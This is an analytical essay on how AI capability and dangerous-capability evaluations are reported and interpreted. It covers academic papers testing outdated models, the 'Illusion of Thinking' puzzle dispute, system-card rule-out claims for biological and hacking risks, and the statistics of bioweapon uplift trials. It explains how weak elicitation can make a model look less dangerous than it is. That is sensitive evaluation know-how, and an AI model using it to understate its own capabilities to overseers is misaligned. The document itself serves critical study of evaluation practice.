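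The estimate includes a correction for the language model's mistakes. It labelled about 42% of abstracts as class-level. Compared with labels based on two human coders' work, it caught about 75% of the real cases and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If the true share is p, then

0.42 = 0.75p + 0.05(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 53%. The auditors' own correction works paper by paper and arrives at nearly the same figure. The humans also disagreed at times. Using one coder's labels alone would give 50.2%, and using the other's would give 58.6%.

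Claims about AI in general can overstate or understate what it can do. A study of one model on one set of cases may overstate its result if it concludes that "AI can diagnose rare diseases", or understate what a better model would do if it concludes that "AI cannot diagnose rare diseases". Gringras and Salahshoor expected negative papers to have tested models further behind the frontier than positive papers had. The data did not confirm this. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in negative papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. That interval is evidence against a large difference, although errors in labelling papers as positive or negative could have hidden a small one.

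Even so, the same lag probably weakens negative conclusions more than positive ones. A 2026 model would very likely pass an exam that a 2023 model passed, but a reader learns little about the newer model from the older one's failure. Bowman's rule treats failures differently for the same reason.

The audit shows that readers often can't tell whether a paper's result would change with a newer model. It does not show that any result would change, because the auditors did not rerun the tests, and the best models may also fail some of the tasks. The phrase "capability misrepresentation" in the audit's subtitle could easily suggest the stronger claim that the literature understates what AI can do.

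### How small losses compound

Besides choosing an old model, researchers may fail to get the best out of it. Among full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% state whether the authors had it switched on. For models that can use tools such as web search, only 5.6% state whether the authors allowed them. *Frontier Lag* includes a simple calculation of how such losses could add up. If nine factors, such as tools, prompts and reasoning effort, each leave a model with 95% of its performance, then together they leave

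0.95^9 = 0.63

or 63%. At 90% each, the model keeps only 39%.

Gringras and Salahshoor also tried this on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software bugs. They started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and applied nine downgrades, which lowered it to 9.9%. The result is more an illustration than a measurement, because only three of the nine steps use scores measured on that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model. They estimated the other six from the nearest published comparisons.

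Multiplying the losses assumes that each one cuts the score by the same proportion whether or not the others occur, which is seldom true. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks with both tools and extended reasoning, and 72% if it loses either one. Each loss leaves 90% of the score, so multiplication predicts about 65% without both. But the model may have made up for the loss of one by relying on the other, for example by reasoning through calculations when it had no tools. Losing both could then be far worse, leaving perhaps 40%. Or the model may use its extra reasoning mostly to plan how to use its tools. The reasoning is then of little use without them, and losing both might still leave 70%. The 63% figure illustrates that small losses can matter, but it is a poor basis for correcting any particular score. Developers who test their own models for dangerous abilities face the same uncertainty.

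### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell a model's limits from the limits of the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles of increasing size to models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need at least 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

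Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and soon failed completely as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also reasoned less, although they had not reached their token limit. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The team concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the findings.

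In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment. The reply credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that a model can write only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves. That is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen, which need 8,191 moves.

That calculation cannot explain failures at eight disks. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models must write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would exhaust the limit at about seven disks and match the results. After commenters pointed out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. He now argues that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit. In one replication posted online,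 a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks but answered that the errors come too early to be explained by models shortening their answers to save space. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. With about ten, it came within the first 100 of roughly 1,000. Saving space also does not by itself explain why a model would make an illegal move.

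An early mistake doesn't necessarily indicate a fundamental barrier either. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks (0.99^31), 8% of the time with eight, and almost never with ten. Its accuracy would appear to collapse even though its skill at each move stayed the same. This can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error sooner with 12 disks than with ten. That suggests it did not apply one method consistently.

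Lawsen's second objection was simpler and correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but the Apple team had counted these cases as failures by the models. The revised paper leaves them out, calling them "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", which understates the problem. The team maintains that its conclusion still holds because the models it tested already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

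Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. In River Crossing, the model had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which has a long solution but is not hard. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The failure at three pairs that Apple found in the models it tested therefore does not extend to all models.

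The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. The researchers asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they had trouble starting at four disks and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which used only the Tower of Hanoi because every size has a solution, also concluded that token limits were not the main constraint.

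Lawsen also asked several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. This shows that a model can produce the algorithm without being able to carry it out step by step. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs probably appear in the models' training data, so writing one may take little reasoning. Whether the original test understated what the models can do depends on which ability a reader cares about. A customer would let the model run the program, but someone studying how reliably models follow a long procedure would need the model to work through the steps itself.

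Both sides claimed too much. The Apple team drew a conclusion about current approaches in general from a few models and four types of puzzle, including some instances that were impossible to solve. Lawsen wrote that the findings "primarily reflect experimental design limitations", which is true of the largest River Crossing puzzles but not of the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. Results from later models cast more doubt on the Apple team's broad conclusion than on its measurements. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems and helped settle open questions in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Those successes don't show whether it could write out the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

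### What a checklist would catch

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI, with 13 items covering the model, the comparison, the settings and the conclusion. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three:

- the exact model version, as the developer names it
- whether the paper's claim is about the best available models, the models people commonly use, or one particular tier
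- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

They estimate that this would take about two sentences. The checklist's separate specification instead requires papers to give the model version and the test date. Requiring the date seems worthwhile because much of the audit's own uncertainty comes from missing dates.

The checklist would catch a paper that tests "ChatGPT" without stating the version, or one that tests a small, cheap model and presents the result as the limit of the technology. It would also give readers the facts that Bowman's rule requires, except whether someone built the test to trick the model. Journals could apply the checklist to negative claims as easily as to positive ones.

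A paper can fully disclose its methods and still report a bad test, however, since an accurate description of a poor prompt would pass the checklist. The Apple paper names its models, prints its prompts, states its token limit and compares models with reasoning on and off, so it would satisfy much of the checklist even though some of its puzzles were impossible to solve. The last item, on whether the conclusion matches the evidence, might have led a reviewer to question "fundamental barriers", but applying it requires more judgment than checking for a version number.

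The checklist would not make better models affordable either. According to the audit, running a test on a leading reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as on a smaller model from the same company. Authors could complete all 13 items and still test an old model because it is all they can afford, so Gringras and Salahshoor also ask funders to include the cost of access in research grants.

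## How system cards conclude that a model is not dangerous

A system card that underrates a model's capabilities misinforms readers, as an academic paper would, but it can also lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. System cards therefore need to be accurate when they make rule-out claims, which state that test results show a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### The logic of a rule-out claim

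Most rule-out claims have the same structure:

1. A model that cannot do X cannot cause harm Y.
2. This model failed a test of X.
3. Therefore this model cannot cause harm Y.

For example, X might be troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and Y might be helping a novice make a biological weapon. The argument can fail in three ways.

X may not be necessary for Y. A novice might get laboratory advice from an experienced accomplice and use the model for other parts of the work.

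A test may underestimate a model's abilities because it shows only what the model did with particular prompts, tools and attempts, and someone else may get more out of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Testing therefore cannot show that a model lacks an ability unless the testers have reason to think they came close to its best performance.

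Finally, the developer may not have set a failing score before running the test. If it decides what counts as failure after seeing the result, almost any score can support the conclusion that the model is safe.

How much a failed test proves depends on how often a dangerous model would fail it. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. A harmless model would fail their test 90% of the time, and a dangerous one, properly tested, only 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

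0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 2%

If poor elicitation makes a dangerous model fail half the time, the same formula gives 19%. The system card would report the same failure in both cases, so readers need to know how the developer ran the test.

### Stein-Perlman's review of three companies

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. His main complaint was that the companies reported their models' strong results on dangerous tasks but rarely explained why those results indicated safety.

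OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of o3. The model matched or beat human experts on three and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI said was "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were nearing the maximum. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put o3 below its danger threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how well people did on them.

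Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not say what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the outcome. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. That is weak reassurance, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a somewhat weaker model might be too.

The hacking claims had similar gaps. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, but it did not say what score would have been sufficient. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of the puzzles. OpenAI also said the models could not break into realistic simulated networks unless testers gave them solution code. This is evidence that the models could not carry out an attack alone, but a skilled attacker who wrote some of the code might still find them useful.

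Anthropic did explain why one set of hacking puzzles mattered, arguing that models without the skills they test are unlikely to run attacks by themselves or to give experts much help. But on its three simulated networks, which it called a key indicator, it said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

Stein-Perlman also collected cases in which better elicitation, or a different way of counting attempts, changed the score a great deal:

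| Test | Original score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | About 0.15, with one attempt | About 0.72, recalculated by Google DeepMind to allow several attempts |
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, from Anthropic | 0.51, from METR |
| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100%, from other researchers |

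Allowing more attempts could produce the Google DeepMind result without a better model. A model with a 15% chance of solving each task in one attempt has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight, by the formula for pass@k. Allowing several attempts is as reasonable in AI research as in hacking. Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts, reasoning that developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. By 2025 it allowed one attempt on AI research tasks.

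The RE-Bench gap is harder to interpret. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, so the reported improvement from Sonnet 3.6 was a tenth of the gap between Anthropic's and METR's scores for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that it may have had a good reason. If both organisations scored the work in the same way, Sonnet 3.6 was far more capable than Anthropic's figure suggested. Otherwise, readers can infer little about elicitation from the two scores.

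Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous, but the test Meta used to reach that conclusion could not support it.

The review also concludes that models' reported capabilities are "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker" than their true ones. This claim goes further than the review's evidence, since Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked and says there is too little public information for a systematic analysis. The review's complaint about missing explanations is better supported because anyone can check it against the reports.

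In one of two main objections, readers called the argument circular and asked who decides what counts as a good test. But the review's main request is that companies state their own standards, which they can do without agreeing on a common one.

Another reader argued that benchmarks do not require long-term memory or learning from experience, and that this explains much of the gap between test scores and real usefulness. On this view, a model can score at expert level without being dangerous, and very high thresholds are defensible. This is a serious defence of the companies' conclusions, but it also means that the tests provide little evidence that a model is either dangerous or safe. The same reader could not see why, given this, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

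In the same discussion, Stein-Perlman wondered whether the tests matter at all and did not expect their results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what a system card would have to contain for outsiders to judge claims that a model is not dangerous. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which the team refined with comments from 23 outside experts. Graders give each criterion one point, half a point or none. They grade only the reporting, so a card could get full marks despite a poor test and a wrong conclusion, as long as readers could see what was wrong.

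One criterion covers which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. In the standard's invented example, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Science students average 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than the students clearly lacks the skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to more testing, because a model can do well on an easy test without having expert-level skill.

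Another criterion concerns what evidence would have overturned the overall conclusion. In the invented example, the developer tells the British and American government AI institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the expert average on two or more benchmarks, and another is that novices who use it improve by at least 30 percentage points. Anyone with the results could check whether the developer had followed its rule.

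STREAM also asks for results under different test conditions. In its example, an invented model averages 47% with the standard setup, and 64% with extra tools, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. Experts average 62%, so a developer that reported only one setup could choose whether its model appeared above or below expert level.

### Three model reports compared

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM reporting standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them independently graded most of the tests, all three settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They had also helped to write STREAM, so the grades reflect their own view of good reporting.

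Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were each fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation and stating what would falsify the conclusion.

On a virology test that all three companies used, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind's chart showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to the chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison on that test is too favourable to the model.

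The virology test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures, also shows how an easy format can hide progress. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a version that requires them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

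Reed and colleagues suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score possible on the easier version. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this task than o1. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore its advice. But OpenAI could have warned readers that its version was easier, as it did when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

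Three reports from one spring cannot represent the whole industry, and Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already relatively open. Their impression is that reports have since become more detailed.

Broader audits have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each of several features. The average was 0.56 for stating assumptions, such as how a test relates to real-world outcomes, and 0.35 for describing the testers' access and resources. Readers need the assumptions to judge whether X is necessary for Y, and the details of access to judge whether the test undermeasured X. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) found that 96.5% of public benchmark results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, though its sample covers all kinds of benchmarks, not just tests for danger.

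Official guidance does not fully solve this problem either. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says that readers must be able to assess whether a test measures what it is claimed to measure and reflects real conditions of use. But NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide to automated testing posted on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

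### What would contradict the hedged conclusions

Hedged wording can make a conclusion hard to test even when the developer reports the scores. The coding scheme adapted from medicine requires coders to consider what result would have made a hedged conclusion false.

OpenAI's claim that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help would be false if the model already did so or was nowhere near doing so. OpenAI described neither result. It treated expert-level scores on three of four tests as compatible with its claim, though they might suggest that the model had already crossed the threshold. The phrase does imply that a slightly better model would cross it, which later tests could check.

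Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This would be true both of a model that never helped and of one that helped most of the time with most stages. To make the claim testable, the company would have to say how many stages there were and what success rate counted as consistent. Consistency may also be the wrong standard, since an attacker may be able to try again after a failure.

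Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 concluded that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons. This is a claim about the limits of the evidence, and it would be false if Opus 4 had clearly failed a test that any dangerous model would pass. Because the hedge obliged Anthropic to release the model under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, it is less suspicious than one that would have let the company carry on as before.

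OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model near a threshold and were uncertain about it. Anthropic treated the uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, while OpenAI placed its model just below the threshold. A developer's default for uncertain cases can therefore matter more than the scores, and a system card should state that default.

### System cards in 2026

As models improved, they began to pass the tests that developers had used to rule out danger. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* still had a section called "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" (ASL-4 is the next safety level up). The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 said that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy", according to gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic went ahead anyway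 based on a staff survey.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview says the company will put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" tests. The model had reached the top of many of the most objective ones. The remaining evidence was performance trends, which the card calls "highly noisy and backward-looking", and staff reports, which it calls "inherently subjective". The card adds that where safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer matters less to the overall risk.

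For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic has largely moved from claiming that its models are not capable enough to be dangerous to claiming that its safeguards are sufficient. Its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 says that catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations" (Anthropic, 2026). This claim is testable, because it would be contradicted if people repeatedly got past the safeguards. But the evidence for it can have the same weakness as evidence that a model lacks a capability. For example, the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards against hacking. To judge that result, readers need to know how hard the testers tried to find one.

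Anthropic still says its models are below its threshold for novel weapons, but with less confidence. In April, the threshold was the ability to "significantly help" expert-backed teams create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The Mythos Preview card says that on "a very literal reading", that model and many others already gave significant help by making such teams more productive in general. Anthropic said this was not the risk it had in mind, treated the threshold as not crossed, and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, the threshold was the ability to replace the rare experts such a project would need.

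Anthropic had a reasonable defence. A threshold that any useful research tool crosses doesn't help identify the dangerous ones, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. But it settled the meaning of the threshold after seeing what the model could do, which registering criteria in advance should prevent. In June, Anthropic called its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

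Anthropic also clears some models by comparing them with others. It concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This comparison is stronger than the earlier one between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be below that threshold. But any mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Sonnet 5. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the last, even as abilities rise to a worrying level.

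Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, states criteria for its automated biology tests. It calls them "benchmarks of notable capability".

| Test | Relevant to | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Known weapons | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Known weapons | The expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
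| DNA screening test | Known weapons | All criteria met for all 10 targets | Met for 1 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | Novel weapons | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | Exceeded on both measures |
| Prediction of which modified virus shells assemble | Novel weapons | Better than a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

On known weapons, the body of the card says that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and that Anthropic assumes it has as a precaution. The executive summary says more firmly that "we judge that the model has" these capabilities. The summary makes the model sound more dangerous than the body does, though the safeguards are the same either way.

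The model exceeded a benchmark on both tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic still concluded that it was below the threshold. The card describes these tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so low scores could have helped to rule out danger, but the model's high scores do not show whether it is dangerous. Anthropic instead based its conclusion on weaknesses that experts observed, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgment.

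Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Several 4s would be evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, but the card does not say how many would change it. The panel was also small, and its three chemistry experts disagreed. Two rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and one gave it 0.

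Another result in the card supports the opposite conclusion. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, planned a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the work of specialists in the field from that of other biologists, and Anthropic agreed that the non-specialists had "largely" overcome their lack of expertise. This is weak evidence that the model can replace the world-leading experts that the threshold refers to, because there were only five teams and no such experts took part, but it should still be weighed against the experts' criticisms.

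The experts' tests may also have underestimated the model's capabilities. They mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the released one. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the card, agrees that the model probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. However, it objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its biological conclusions.

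Anthropic had not settled how to interpret a high score on a test of online influence campaigns. When the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation, Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people. The simulation is a fair reason for doubt, but it would have been an equally good reason to doubt a low score.

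Anthropic's cards now state what would count as a notable score on individual tests. They do not give a rule for combining the scores with the expert opinion that decides the hardest cases. OpenAI and Google may not have made similar changes.

### Why developers withhold details

Developers' main reason for withholding details is that publishing them could help someone cause harm. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, set out this concern in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which warns of information hazards, where a report reveals something dangerous, and attention hazards, where it draws notice to a possible misuse. It recommends publishing general methods and main findings but sharing full threat descriptions and detailed interpretation only with trusted experts. Experts disagreed about how much to disclose about elicitation,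 and many wanted the details made public.

Reed and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, and published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. SecureBio gives even the developers whose models it tests only summary results, without answers or scoring details, so that they cannot train for particular tasks. It also publishes its own assessments where appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

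These reasons explain some omissions better than others. The Forum itself recommends publishing one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed, yet none of the three reports from spring 2025 did so. Knowing that a developer would have worried about a score above 60% would not help an attacker either. Developers have a better reason for not publishing such a threshold, because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not be able to reduce that judgment to a rule. Reed and colleagues accept this, but suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would raise the risk level, which the developer could later revise with an explanation.

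When details are sensitive, STREAM lets a developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the system card. Some experts the Forum cites also want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Details about a harmless model should be less dangerous to publish, and outsiders need them to check the claim. By the same reasoning, developers have grounds to publish less once they accept that a model may be dangerous and rely on safeguards.

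## Trials that find no significant uplift

Once models score too high on benchmarks for developers to rule out danger that way, uplift trials offer more direct evidence because they measure how much a model helps people. The spin categories adapted from medicine fit uplift trials better than they fit any other AI test, because uplift trials have randomly assigned arms, chosen outcomes and a significance test, as clinical trials do.

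A drug company hopes to find a significant difference between the arms of its trial, but an AI developer testing for danger would rather find none, so the usual direction of spin reverses. Ordinary statistical caution then works in the developer's favour. The small samples, demanding outcomes and strict significance thresholds that make it harder to claim a nonexistent benefit in medicine also make it harder to detect a real risk in an uplift trial.

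Few developers have published such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial.

### What a nonsignificant result can rule out

A nonsignificant result can still be compatible with a large effect. Suppose 50 novices work with a model and 50 without, and 20% of those without it succeed. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the smallest rise this trial has 80% power to detect is about

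(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.25

or 25 percentage points, so the model would have to raise the success rate from 20% to 45%. If the model doubled the rate to 40%, the trial would miss the effect about four times in ten. If the model raised it to 30%, the trial would miss the effect about four times in five.

Even identical results in both arms would not rule out a sizeable effect. If 10 of the 50 people in each arm succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −16 to +16 percentage points.

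To show that a model gives little help, researchers would need something like a noninferiority trial. In medicine, this design tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one. The researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would accept, and the trial succeeds only if the confidence interval excludes anything worse. In an uplift trial, the upper end of the interval would have to fall below the margin. If the model truly makes no difference, the number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of showing this is

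n = 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / margin²

A margin of 10 percentage points requires about 250 people per arm, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,000. With 50 people per arm, the margin would have to be about 22 points, which is large enough to accept a model that doubles novices' success rate. The right margin depends on how much extra help would be dangerous, which statistics can't determine.

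### The OpenAI and RAND studies of early 2024

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published one of the first uplift studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from 2023. Experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64).

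The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. Scores varied so much between teams that the study had 80% power only for an effect of at least about 1.4 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst internet-only teams. One of the two models also refused many questions, so the scores partly reflect its safeguards.

RAND wrote in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which is defensible because it refers to what the study could measure. In its key findings, it described attack planning as beyond the models' "capability frontier". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group. A coder would mark the last two statements as treating a nonsignificant difference as equivalence.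 As Walsh points out, the study tested only planning, so the claim about the risk of an attack goes beyond what RAND tested. No team produced a workable plan, which shows that the task was hard but doesn't establish that the models gave little help.

Mouton and colleagues published every team's score and said that a larger study would be more sensitive, but the caveat that reached the press was weaker. DailyAI quotes Mouton as warning that future models might close the knowledge gap even though "today's LLMs aren't able to". This warning allows for better models later, but not for the possibility that the study missed an effect. RAND doesn't sell language models, so researchers can overstate a null result even when they have no product to protect.

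In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that this uplift was "not large enough to be conclusive".

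The significance threshold was the most disputed part of the analysis. OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Without it, someone who runs 20 tests at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If it corrected for all 50 combinations, a result needed a p-value below 0.001 to be significant. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that, without a correction.

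Marcus argued that the correction for multiple comparisons was inappropriate, because it is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis, and this study was plainly testing whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI could reply that it had not named total accuracy as the main outcome, and that choosing it after seeing the results would also be a form of selection. Registering a primary outcome would have avoided the dispute. But OpenAI itself wrote that in tests for danger, false negatives are "potentially much more costly than false positives", which is a good reason not to rely on a correction that makes false negatives more common.

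Marcus also overstated some results. He compared the experts' improvement on all five tasks to flipping five coins and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so a few strong participants in one arm could have raised its scores on several of them. He also highlighted one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 17% of the time.

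OpenAI's phrase "at most" turns an estimate into an upper limit. The coder marks it as a mild case of equivalence that understates the possible uplift, since the true effect could be larger than the average the study found. OpenAI gets credit for the next sentence and for stating that its sample allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". Some coverage left out the uncertainty. The headline of Anders's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (2024) mentioned only the small effect. The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* called GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", although average scores had risen with GPT-4.

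Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now of historical interest. OpenAI later classed its ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that newer models could already guide motivated users.

### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

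Anthropic's 2025 trial found a large difference between groups, which left the question of whether it was large enough to matter. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
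|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

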